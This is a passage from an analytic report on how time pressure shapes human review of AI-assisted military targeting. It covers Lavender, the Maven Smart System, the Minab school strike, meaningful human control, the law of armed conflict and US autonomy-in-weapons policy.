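Allies can also set the pace. An essay in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional forum, describes an Australian commander in a coalition who must answer for AI-derived recommendations without being able to audit them fully, "on a clock that closes in ninety seconds". The commander may feel that a deadline chosen by a partner is as fixed as one set by an incoming missile.

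### The military case for speed

Militaries have good reasons to want faster targeting. Before AI, they often collected far more information than they could analyze. Joseph Votel, who led US Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his forces left much of it unused because they had too few analysts. Unwatched video might show a hidden rocket launcher, or children entering a building that an old file lists as a barracks. Software that processes all of this information could therefore make strikes more careful as well as more frequent.

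Some targets also don't stay in place for long. A mobile launcher may fire and drive away within minutes, and destroying it on the ground leaves fewer missiles for air defences elsewhere to stop. Iran's missile fire at the United Arab Emirates fell steeply after the first day of the 2026 war. American and Israeli strikes on launchers may explain part of that fall, though Iran may also have been running out of missiles or saving them. If the strikes did help, attacking quickly gave air-defence crews in the Gulf more time for each decision.

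Competition between militaries adds to the argument for speed. Flournoy, a former senior Pentagon official, warned in a statement to the US Senate that AI could let China raise the tempo of its operations beyond what the United States can match. She concluded that the Pentagon should adopt responsible AI faster. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which has serious doubts about the reliability of such systems, accepts that no human team can process information at the same scale and speed. A force that decides faster can hit an enemy's headquarters before it sends out orders. It may also end the war sooner, sparing soldiers and civilians who would have died even without targeting errors.

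How much this matters depends on the target. Suppose that 10 of every 100 recommendations are wrong, and five more minutes of checking would raise the number of errors caught from one to six. The extra checking prevents five wrongful attacks, but some real targets leave in the meantime. The table assumes that targets leave at random times, with the average shown.

| | Mobile launchers | Buildings in military use |
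|---|---|---|
| Average time before the target leaves | 30 minutes | 30 days |
| Real targets lost during the extra five minutes, out of 90 | About 14 | About 0.01 |
| The extra check is worthwhile if a wrongful attack is at least | 2.8 times as bad as a missed target | 1/480 as bad as a missed target |

Reasonable people could disagree about spending the extra five minutes on a launcher, since a launcher that escapes may fire at a city. Waiting that long to strike a building has almost no downside, so a force that reviews buildings as quickly as launchers gives up a safeguard for very little gain.

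Competition can also turn chosen pressure into imposed pressure. If one side strikes faster, the other has less time before its own forces are attacked, so it speeds up too. Amoroso and colleagues argue that the fear of falling behind already shapes the doctrine of the leading powers. In *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”*, a paper for a European think tank, Küsters and Conradie (2026) accept that limiting only one side would put it at a disadvantage without producing the humanitarian benefits that would justify the limits. They therefore want limits that each side can verify. This reasoning fits a war between China and the United States much better than a campaign against an enemy with no comparable targeting system.

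Küsters and Conradie also reject the claim that AI targeting spares civilians by being more precise. They find no evidence that it has done so in recent wars, and argue that precise identification does little good when there are too many targets to leave time for catching mistakes. Their evidence comes from campaigns that differed in many other ways, including how much civilian harm commanders would accept, so it can't isolate the effect of the software.

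Haste may also leave too little time to judge separately whether a lawful strike is wise. Summers (2026) writes in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* that in British targeting, a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful and a policy adviser considers whether it should go ahead. A lawful attack on a senior commander in a crowded district might still split a coalition or turn local people against it. No fixed rule settles such a case, and the advisers need information that the targeting file may not contain. Summers thinks Western militaries cannot keep their present form of oversight at machine speed, but wants them to redesign it rather than give it up.

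### Lavender and the 20-second review

The best-known claim about rushed review comes from +972's second investigation, which Yuval Abraham published in April 2024. It concerned Lavender, a system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. One source told Abraham that he normally gave each person about 20 seconds before authorising a bombing, just long enough to check that the target was male. He said human reviewers often served only as a "rubber stamp". The investigation also reported that Lavender made what the army regarded as errors in about 10 per cent of cases. Some of the people it marked had only a loose connection to a militant group, or none at all.

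Checking a target's sex would catch a woman the software had marked by mistake, but not a male relative or neighbour, or a man using a militant's old phone. If most of the people marked by mistake were men, this check alone would catch hardly any of the 10 per cent.

The Israeli army rejected the account in a statement to the Guardian that month, denying that it used AI to identify militants or predict who was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently to verify that it met the legal definition and the army's own restrictions.

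The statement and the investigation conflict less than they seem to, because an army can require an independent examination while its officers spend 20 seconds on it. The anonymous sources could report what they did themselves, but not show how typical it was. The army could have shown this from its own records, but it published no review times.

Kahn and colleagues, whose experiment found less automation bias among West Point cadets than among the public, cite later press reporting in a footnote and write that the story of operators with only seconds to decide "was likely incorrect". In their view, the use of Lavender instead reflected the confidence levels that commanders had accepted, and therefore Israel's rules of engagement.

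The software gives each person a score, and everyone who scores above a set confidence level goes on the list. Suppose that the 1,000 highest-scoring names include 50 mistakes and the next 1,000 include 250. If a commander lowers the confidence level to take in both groups, 15 per cent of the whole list is wrong, but so are 25 per cent of the added names. Someone who looks only at the overall error rate may not notice that the rate is higher among the additions.

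If the threshold caused most of the errors, longer reviews would have helped only where reviewers could apply a stricter standard than their commanders had set. An analyst given an hour would still have approved a man as a target if his weak link to Hamas met the threshold. The errors would have resulted mainly from an earlier decision, when a senior officer with plenty of time chose how many mistakes to accept.

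The footnote is brief, though, and Kahn and colleagues say the details of the Israeli controversy are outside the scope of their paper. Both accounts could also be true, because lowering the threshold in the example above doubles the list, which halves the time the same reviewers can spend on each name. A permissive threshold can therefore produce both hasty reviews and more errors to catch.

### Maven and a thousand targets in a day

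The main American system is the Maven Smart System, built by Palantir. It combines data from many sensors on a digital map and uses computer vision to help find targets. Klare (2026) cites senior US officials in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* as saying that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and to help choose weapons. A deputy defence secretary's memo, described in Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026), gives Maven permanent funding. Every regional US command already uses it.

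Kahn and colleagues report that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven with 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had needed more than 2,000. They describe the gain as a hundredfold reduction in time, but the staffing figures alone give a factor of 100.

A force can use such a saving to check more carefully or to employ fewer people. If 2,000 people each worked eight hours on a day with 1,000 targets, they could spend 16 hours of work on each target, while 20 people could spend less than ten minutes. This comparison exaggerates the loss of review time, because most of the 2,000 were support staff who did not review targets. But someone who spends hours assembling a file by hand may notice that a photograph is old or that two reports contradict each other, even if that work is not formally a review.

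In the war that began on 28 February 2026, US forces struck more than 1,000 Iranian targets in the first 24 hours. Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, calling the assault nearly "double the scale" of the opening attack on Iraq in 2003. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that favours wider military use of AI, cites Cooper's later figure of 5,500 targets by 11 March, an average of roughly 400 a day after the first day.

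A day has 86,400 seconds, so 1,000 targets a day is one every 86 seconds. It would be easy to conclude that a person had 86 seconds to review each target, but that is true only if one person reviewed all of them in turn, without a break. Reviewers can work in parallel:

time per check = reviewers on duty × length of the day ÷ (proposed targets × checks per target)

| Illustrative arrangement for 1,000 strikes in 24 hours | Time per check |
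|---|---|
| One reviewer, always on duty | 86 seconds |
| 20 reviewers always on duty, one check per target | 29 minutes |
| 20 reviewers in total, each working 12 hours | 14 minutes |
| 20 always on duty, who review three proposals for every strike | 10 minutes |
| The same, with three people checking each proposal | 3 minutes |
| 20 always on duty, with half the targets fully reviewed before the war | 58 minutes for each of the others |

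The figure of 20 reviewers comes from the Army's earlier work with Maven, and no published figure shows how many people reviewed targets for the Iran campaign. The 1,000 targets are those US forces struck, whether or not Maven proposed them. Planners may have prepared many of these targets months earlier, as attackers who choose the date of a war usually can.

The same daily total is therefore compatible with reviews of a minute or an hour, and did not require very short ones. Twenty people who spent 20 seconds on each target could review more than 86,000 in 24 hours. If American reviewers had only seconds, the likely causes would be too few reviewers, too many proposals arriving at once, or a single officer who had to sign everything.

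Adding analysts does not give a commander who personally approves every strike more time for each decision. Approving 1,000 strikes in 24 hours leaves 86 seconds for each one, even if every file reflects a week of careful work. The commander can delegate some approvals, or approve groups of similar targets, but then has to trust subordinates.

Kahn and colleagues write that during the campaign Maven reportedly brought information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. According to Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026), human judgement remained central to targeting. Both may be right, since commanders can get information faster and still have as much time as before to think about it. Newer tools may further test whether they keep that time. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within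 seconds’*, describes software meant to supply options even faster, and reports continuing concern about how to govern it.

### The Minab school strike

On the first day of the war, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Primary School in Minab, in southern Iran. Klare reports more than 170 dead, most of them pupils, while Common Dreams, an American progressive news site, reports at least 175. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) says about 120 of the dead were children.

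President Trump at first blamed Iran, then said he did not know enough to assign blame. The New York Times reported in March that Pentagon investigators had preliminarily concluded that US forces were responsible, through a targeting mistake. The day after that report, Democratic lawmakers wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth. According to Common Dreams, they asked whether Maven had identified the school as a target and, if so, whether a person had verified it.

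The Pentagon had still not published its findings by 26 November 2026, according to Newsweek. Investigators began work in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Lawmakers publicly demanded the results on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg story that the report had been almost finished for months, and that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold it until at least after the 3 November elections.

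Press reports citing US officials have blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Press TV's *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026) attributes the quotation in its title to officials involved in the inquiry. The Iranian state owns Press TV and has an obvious interest in the story, so the account needs confirmation from other sources.

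Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven was reportedly running Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

Küsters and Conradie go much further and call it "increasingly certain" that Claude, working within Maven, identified the school as a target. They cite a newsletter post and a Guardian article, but the article's title treats the blame on AI as a distraction from something worse.

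| Claim about Minab | Support | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A strike destroyed a school and killed more than 170 people, most of them children | Many independent reports, with small differences in the toll | Established |
| US forces carried it out by mistake | Officials' account of the inquiry's preliminary conclusion | Well supported, but the Pentagon has published no findings |
| The intelligence was out of date | Officials quoted in the press | Alleged |
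| Staff ignored warnings | Officials quoted in the press | Alleged |
| People relied too much on AI | Officials quoted in the press; Palantir denies that its software was at fault | Alleged and disputed |
| Maven or Claude selected the school | Küsters and Conradie, from thin sources | Alleged |
| The reviewers had too little time | No published review times | Unknown |

Time pressure would matter differently under each of the three alleged causes. If the only fault was an old file, more time would have helped only if the reviewer had used it to obtain a recent image. If somebody had given a warning, it matters whether the warning reached a person who could remove the target, and how long that person had to read it. Over-reliance on AI could happen at any speed, and the experiments on automation bias found it even when people had time to look.

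Whatever the cause, no incoming weapon forced the United States to hit that building that day. Planners had a good reason to attack many sites at once, because surprise is easily lost. But they chose when the war would begin, and could have finished checking the fixed targets first. Targeting a school by mistake is among the easiest errors to discover by waiting, since a few days of observation would show children arriving in the morning.

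### Which records would reveal the review time

Outsiders argue about Lavender and Minab partly because they have only interviews and totals. A force that wanted to know how carefully its people review targets would need records made at the time:

- when a recommendation appeared, when a reviewer opened it, and when the reviewer approved or rejected it
- which images and reports the reviewer opened, and how old they were
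- how many people were on duty, and how many proposals each of them rejected
- the software's score for the target, the threshold in force and the officer who set it
- whether the target came from the software or from an older list
- what investigators later found at the site, including any mistake.

Review times alone can mislead, because a file may stay open while its reviewer is at lunch, and a ten-second approval may follow weeks of work by other people. The number of rejections is a useful second test. If audits show that 10 per cent of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and the reviewers rejected only five, then they let at least 95 mistakes through, and the review was weak however long it took.

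Some forces may not even record which strikes used AI. Asked about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, the Pentagon said it could not determine whether AI had been used, according to Tech Policy Press. Without that information, a military cannot compare errors in AI-assisted strikes with errors in other strikes, so it cannot know whether the software has made its targeting better or worse.

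### Extending meaningful human control to decision support

The debate on meaningful human control began with weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. Amoroso and colleagues argue that the same problem arises with decision-support systems, even though a person always makes the final decision, because a formal power to refuse is not enough for meaningful control.

Amoroso and colleagues distinguish inherent from induced shortages of time, which correspond closely to imposed and chosen pressure. Their example of an inherent shortage is nuclear early warning, where a missile usually takes less than 30 minutes to arrive. Supporters of AI hope that faster detection will give leaders more time to decide. Amoroso and colleagues reply that even a very accurate system might report an attack that isn't happening, with consequences so grave that people must verify every alarm. If software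 saved four minutes in detection but its opaque reasoning added five minutes of checking, leaders would have one minute less to decide.

Gaza is their example of an induced shortage. They argue that pressure from above made people there match the speed of the machine. They also describe several mental habits that would make this worse. People give more weight to information in front of them than to information they would have to look for, and a list of targets is always in front of the reviewer. Their later judgements tend to stay close to a starting point, which here is the machine's recommendation. Under a tight deadline, they also tend to accept the first answer that comes to mind.

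Their extended standard starts from the International Committee of the Red Cross's position on autonomous weapons, which calls for people to be able to judge whether a weapon is limited to lawful targets, and to intervene. For decision support, they replace this with four abilities. The people who decide must be able to:

- assess whether what the system claims to have detected is true
- form a considered and well-informed judgement about its recommendation
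- evaluate the likely effects of acting on it
- filter out information and advice that they should not follow.

The 20-second check that +972 described would meet no part of this standard. A 29-minute check might meet it, but only if the reviewer could consult something besides the system's own output. Amoroso and colleagues set no minimum time, but propose better design, clearer responsibility and training that encourages scepticism. They would prefer to put these measures in a treaty or, failing that, in each country's military manuals.

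The standard applies less well if Kahn and colleagues are right about Lavender. A reviewer could have all four abilities and still have to approve a target because it met the commander's threshold. Control would then have to cover the person who sets the threshold, who would need to know how many wrong names each setting adds. The demand for clear responsibility at the design stage suggests this broader control, but the four abilities describe someone reviewing one recommendation at a time.

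Amoroso and colleagues also consider the press reports enough to conclude that Israel failed to take the precautions the law of war requires. Their analysis of induced pressure does not depend on that conclusion and would apply to any headquarters that rewarded approvals and gave reviewers too little time.

Other work supports extending the debate to AI decision support. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's report, SIPRI (2025), compares autonomous weapons with AI decision support and finds that both change people's role in targeting. The US House of Representatives has begun to consider the same gap. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* quotes a Hudson Institute analyst as saying that a House proposal would require some form of governance for the decision-support systems used in planning strikes on Iran.

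### The September hearing

At the hearing of 16 September 2026 before the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the House, witnesses doubted that human approval ensures control. In its notice, the commission asked whether existing law is sufficient and warned of the "erosion of meaningful human control over life-and-death decisions". The five witnesses came from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston.

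Oliverio reports the warning that AI shortens the time available to intervene as it takes a larger part in identifying and recommending targets. Critics extended this concern beyond weapons that can attack by themselves. Human Rights Watch (2026) had already made a similar argument in June, when it called that month's United Nations exchanges on military AI an opportunity for states to clarify how existing law applies and identify where new law is needed. The organisation fears that states will come to substitute a machine's probabilities for legal assessment, gradually weakening the protection of civilians.

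The hearing is good evidence of what informed critics fear but weaker evidence of how American reviewers work, because none of the five witnesses represented the Pentagon or a company that supplies the software. The most useful question is how long people spent on each target in Iran, and someone from Central Command could have answered it.

### The revised American targeting doctrine

The Pentagon approved a new version of its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. Bloomberg revealed the change on 25 June from internal documents. The next day, *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026) summarised Bloomberg's story and described the new doctrine as opening the way to greater use of AI in designating targets. The Pentagon has not released the text, and the latest public edition dates from 2018.

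Secondhand accounts disagree on the most important point, which is whether AI already starts strikes. *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, a blog post by the software company SoftwareSeni, says that AI now starts strikes and commanders supervise them, with a veto they may have only seconds to use.

Sputnik's *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026) gives a more cautious account. It reports that people initiate actions under the present rules, but that the doctrine allows for a possible later move to systems in which AI initiates them under human control. It also reports that the doctrine suggests the speed of future wars and the progress of America's rivals may require fully autonomous systems. A Joint Staff spokesman said the revision followed several years of study and drew on lessons from various situations.

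Sputnik's version is the more believable of the two, even though Sputnik is Russian state media. It distinguishes present rules from future possibilities, and Russian propagandists would have gained more from claiming that American machines already start attacks. If Sputnik's version is accurate, the doctrine still requires a person to start an attack, but it also prepares for a change from human approval to human veto in offensive operations.

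Such a change would bring a method from ship defence into offensive targeting, where there is often no incoming missile, the usual reason for using it. The machine could fire at a building simply because a reviewer did not object in time. The doctrine's reported argument about the speed of future wars would be strongest when the target is a mobile launcher or the enemy can strike back within minutes. It does not justify a deadline for reviewing a fixed target.

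## What do law and military policy require when there is no time to deliberate?

The law of armed conflict has no exception for decisions that people must make in seconds. It requires them to take feasible precautions, and what is feasible depends partly on the time they have. Military policy adds rules on how much of an engagement a machine may handle, and American policy treats saturation attacks as a special case.

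### The duty to verify a target

The main rules are in the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty on wars between states. Under Article 57, people who plan or decide on an attack must do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is military. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

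Under Article 50, if it is unclear whether a person is a civilian, they count as one. Under Article 52, a building that normally has a civilian use, such as a house or a school like the one in Minab, counts as civilian if it is unclear whether the enemy is using it for military action.

The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified the protocol. But the International Committee of the Red Cross considers its main rules on precautions to be customary law that binds every state, and the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. Under a July 2023 revision of the manual, American forces must also presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military targets. The previous edition stated that the law contained no such presumption.

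The protocol defines attacks as violence against an adversary "whether in offence or in defence", so an air-defence crew must take precautions too. For fighting at sea or in the air, it requires "all reasonable precautions", which the Red Cross's commentary reads as slightly less demanding than "all feasible precautions". These rules protect civilians, not a force's own pilots, so military policy and rules of engagement governed the Patriot and Gettysburg shootdowns of friendly aircraft.

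### How the time available changes the duty

Several states declared on joining the protocol that "feasible" means "practicable or practically possible" in the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. A ship's crew and a headquarters therefore have the same duty to verify, but the steps it requires of them differ. The table applies this duty to the illustrative decision windows given earlier.

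| Possible target | Time to decide | What a careful officer could do |
|---|---|---|
| Missile at 900 m/s | About 11 seconds | Read the label, speed and height |
| Missile at 300 m/s | About 61 seconds | Also send an electronic query and ask a colleague |
| Single propeller-driven drone | About 18 minutes | Also call air traffic control |
| Building on a target list | Often days | Obtain a recent image and check it against other intelligence |

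An officer who didn't call air traffic control could be blameless in the first case and negligent in the third. Lawyers judge the decision by the information reasonably available at the time, so a crew does not break the law just because its target was an airliner. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the United Nations war crimes tribunal called the duty to do everything feasible "high but not absolute".

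The rule on doubt works better for buildings than for radar tracks. A school's normal use is known, so the question is whether the enemy has changed it. A crew facing an unknown track doesn't know what the object is, so it can't tell whether the presumption for civilian objects applies. Britain also declared that the presumption for people covers only substantial doubt that remains after an assessment, and does not override a commander's duty to protect the troops. A captain who thinks a missile is approaching would rely on that duty.

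The law sets no percentage at which uncertainty becomes doubt, so there is no legal threshold to apply when software scores its targets. In the earlier example, a quarter of the names added by lowering the confidence level were mistakes. It is hard to see how a commander who knew this could approve one of those names without further evidence about the person and still claim to have no doubt.

The duty to cancel an attack depends on somebody being able to notice the mistake and stop the weapon. The American officer who steered a bomb away from a church in Serbia with three seconds left could do this, but a crew that has launched a self-guiding missile may not be able to. A backlog causes a similar problem when a system fires unless a supervisor vetoes the attack, because the supervisor cannot notice a mistake in a track they never look at. The protocol also requires "constant care" to spare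 civilians, which supports a duty to keep watching where possible, but it does not specify how closely.

### Can a force rely on a deadline it set itself?

The protocol has no rule on time pressure that a force creates itself. A defender of fast targeting could point out that the definition of "feasible" covers all the circumstances at the time, whatever caused them, including military considerations such as surprise. If a commander must hit 50 launchers before their crews scatter, the reviewers really do have little time, and the haste has a military purpose.

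The duty to verify applies to those who plan an attack as well as those who carry it out. The committee on the NATO bombing wrote that commanders must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating intelligence about targets. A planner who sets a quota of 200 targets for a day decides how long each review will last, and longer reviews may have been feasible when the planner set the quota. An officer with 20 seconds to review a target may therefore do everything possible in that time even though the force as a whole has not done everything it could.

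A case from the war between Eritrea and Ethiopia supports this view. In June 1998, Eritrean aircraft attacking Mekele, in northern Ethiopia, dropped cluster bombs on a neighbourhood with a school. The Eritrea–Ethiopia Claims Commission, an arbitration panel, did not find that Eritrea had aimed at civilians. It accepted that the pilots and the people programming the aircraft's computers were inexperienced, and that in the confusion they might have loaded the same wrong target data into two aircraft. In 2004 it still held Eritrea liable for failing to take all feasible precautions. The case was about inexperience more than haste, but both depend on how a government decides to prepare its attacks.

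The best reading is that a force can use a deadline it set to justify skipping checks only if the military reason for the deadline outweighed the need for those checks. A mobile launcher can provide such a reason, unlike a daily quota for buildings. This is an inference from the general rules, and states that value speed may dispute it.

A state may break its duty without anyone involved being guilty of a crime. Prosecutors usually have to prove that the accused meant to attack civilians or knew that the attack would hit them. They could rarely prove this about a rushed reviewer who honestly believed the label, or about the planner who set the quota.

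### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires

American forces also have to follow Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. The current version dates from January 2023. Its central requirement is that designers build such weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The directive has no general requirement for a human in the loop and does not contain that phrase. It expressly covers weapons that select and attack targets without further human input. The required judgement could therefore come from an operator approving a shot, a supervisor watching for mistakes, or a commander who decided earlier where and when to switch the weapon on.

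Leaving "appropriate" undefined lets one policy cover both a gun with seconds to stop a missile and a drone that searches for tanks for hours. A rule requiring approval for every shot would keep the gun from firing in time to protect a ship under attack. But a flexible standard gives an overworked supervisor little help in deciding whether the time allowed is enough. It also makes breaches hard to prove, because the military that wants to use the weapon also decides what level is appropriate.

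Some of the more specific rules concern time. A weapon must complete its engagements within a period and an area that match the commander's and operator's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from the operator. Displays must be readily understandable to trained operators and show clearly which actions are performed by the person and which by the system. These rules limit how long the weapon operates and make its behaviour easier to follow, but they set no minimum time for the operator to think.

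The directive applies only to weapon systems. It covers software built into a weapon to find and rank targets, but may not cover similar software on a headquarters computer, even if that software's recommendations lead to many more strikes. This gap concerns decision-support systems such as Maven. The 2023 text does require rigorous testing of AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, so NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* is too broad when it reports that the directive does not cover the use of AI or specific protocols for testing it.

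### The exemption for saturation attacks

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again from three before the military puts them into service. The officials check, among other things, that the design allows appropriate human judgement and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. The deputy secretary of defence can waive this review if there is an urgent military need.

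Operator-supervised weapons that intercept "time-critical or saturation attacks" are exempt from the senior review. They still require testing, operator training and a legal review, and their users must follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. The exemption dates from the 2012 directive, which the Department of Defense amended slightly in 2017. The 2023 version made several changes.

| | 2012 version | 2023 version |
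|---|---|---|
| Permitted targets | Any lawful target except humans | "Materiel targets" |
| Defence of a base with people in it | Local defence of a fixed site | Also covers weapons located elsewhere and linked by a network |
| Defence of a ship, vehicle or aircraft with people on board | Weapons on board | Weapons on board, linked by a network, or both |
| Defence of deployed drones and uncrewed vessels | Not exempt | Exempt, whether or not the attack is time-critical or saturating |

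The change in the last row weakens the link between the exemption and imposed time pressure. An uncrewed vessel has no crew to lose, and the 2023 text does not require the attack on it to be fast or large. One argument for the change is that nobody on the vessel can approve a shot and the enemy may jam its radio link. But the directive requires an operator who can step in, and jamming would also make it harder for the operator to do so.

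By definition, an operator-supervised weapon must be designed so that operators can stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", even if the weapon malfunctions. Stopping a faulty weapon after four engagements, as in the earlier example, may be acceptable if all four were aimed at drones, but it would be too late if the first was aimed at an airliner. The definition therefore relies on a human being able to intervene in time, even though the exemption is meant for attacks that happen too fast for human approval.

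#### Does a crewed aircraft count as materiel?

The directive leaves the meaning of "materiel" to the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms, which uses the word for the items needed to equip and support military activities. Older editions listed ships, tanks and aircraft as examples. On this reading, an enemy fighter jet is a materiel target even with a pilot inside, because the weapon selects the aircraft, not the person. This also fits the purpose of the exemption, since an air attack on a ship may come from crewed aircraft.

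Someone could object that the word was meant to keep people from becoming targets, and a missile that destroys a crewed aircraft will probably kill its pilot. The 2012 wording, which excluded "humans as targets," raised the same problem. Neither version of the directive settles whether a weapon may select a machine with a human in it. An airliner would not be a lawful target under either version, but the exemption depends on how the military intends to use a weapon, so a mistaken shot would not remove it.

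#### Who decides that an attack is saturating?

The directive does not define "time-critical" or "saturation", and nobody has to declare a saturation attack before the weapon fires. Officials apply the exemption much earlier, when they decide what the weapon is for. They must document that decision before formal development and again before the weapon enters service. A working group of Pentagon officials can advise on whether a weapon needs the senior review, but only if the service or agency responsible for the weapon asks.

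Regional commanders must then make sure that their forces get specific approval before using an exempt weapon outside the exemption. During an attack, the commanders and crews on the spot choose between approval and veto, under their rules of engagement.

Whether an attack is saturating also depends on the defender's staffing. In the earlier queueing example, a fourth operator gave the team some spare capacity, so the same attack could saturate one base but not a better-staffed one nearby. A force that saves money by employing fewer operators could therefore find it easier to argue that it needs automatic fire, and the definitions do not exclude this.

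### The revision ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The order is part of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which sets AI policy for the military and the intelligence agencies. The memorandum calls for faster adoption and the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also for systems that are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable.

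The instruction on the directive mentions the chain of command and operational authorities but not human judgement over the use of force. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". A weapon that fires unless a human vetoes it could meet that definition, and so could one whose operator learned of a mistake only after the first shot. But the definition doesn't cancel the directive's standard, and the memorandum criticises America's competitors for using AI with little regard for appropriate human oversight. A revision could keep the standard's existing wording and still comply with the instruction.

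A week later, Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, objected to the pace in a letter to Pete Hegseth (Senator Gallego's office, 2026). He warned that an update that weakened safeguards or disrupted rigorous reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He doubted that anyone had analysed these risks sufficiently, given the 90-day deadline.

Gallego also argued for caution on strategic grounds, because an allied government might bar American forces from its bases or airspace if an autonomous weapon killed civilians in its country. An adversary could therefore manipulate a hastily introduced system to cause such an incident. He asked six questions, including how the Pentagon would prevent friendly fire, whether or not it resulted from a decision-support system's recommendation, and whether it had briefed allies about autonomous weapons on their territory. He requested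 answers by 26 June.

The 90 days ended on 3 September 2026, and the Pentagon appears not to have published a revised directive by early December. It may have finished one without releasing it, as it did with its targeting doctrine in April. Until a new version takes effect, the 2023 text remains the policy.

The Pentagon is reorganising to use more of these weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a memo of 30 November requires a new command for drones and other uncrewed systems to begin operating on 1 October 2027. The officials in charge wrote that if Congress did not pass the necessary legislation, the defence secretary could delegate existing powers. The pressure to introduce such weapons quickly will therefore continue while the rules for them are being revised.

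### The Senate's draft rules

A directive is internal policy that the Pentagon can rewrite, so some senators want to put its main rules into law. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the 2027 defence act, which included a section on autonomous weapons and military AI. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Republican majority accepted a text based largely on a bill by Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons.

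The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but specifies more of what it involves. The weapons would have to:

- let human operators supervise them, and give those operators adequate monitoring data
- include a way to intervene or stop, and a fail-safe that allows manual control
- keep records of the data and logic used to select targets
- comply with international law, the rules of engagement and Pentagon policy.

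The committee would also write the existing review process into law and ban the use of AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. A new repository would collect failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Its records could supply some of the evidence that accident investigations leave out, including cases where an operator stopped a wrongful shot.

The draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons, and the Arms Control Association describes it as largely endorsing the military's embrace of them. Much of the draft's effect would depend on enforcement. It relies on the Pentagon's office for operational testing to make sure the weapons work in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funds by two thirds.

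O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona contributed a provision to ensure that people retain authority over lethal force. But formal responsibility does not give an officer time to object, and a stop button would meet the requirement for a way to intervene even if nobody had time to use it. In *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, Wilbanks and Chappell (2026) welcome the steps in Congress but argue that important gaps remain in civilian protection.

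The draft had not become law by 8 December 2026. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared a bill that the full House had passed with a Senate committee text that the full Senate had not yet passed. Both chambers released new versions on 8 December, but differences remained, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026).

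In one section of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), Congress is also considering standards for networked, autonomous weapons that protect against small drones, the kind of defence that saturation attacks encourage.

### Britain's answer to the same problem

The British Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. People can provide it by supervising the weapon in real time or by setting its limits beforehand. To show why real-time supervision may fail, the ministry gives the example of a Royal Navy ship under attack from hypersonic weapons. The ship's defences may have to open fire faster than a person could react.

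The British policy therefore accepts that nobody may be able to judge each shot. This is more candid than requiring human supervision when there is no time for it. But "context-appropriate" is as flexible as the American "appropriate", and a government could stretch it to cover a headquarters that was only in a hurry.

### What the United Nations draft would require

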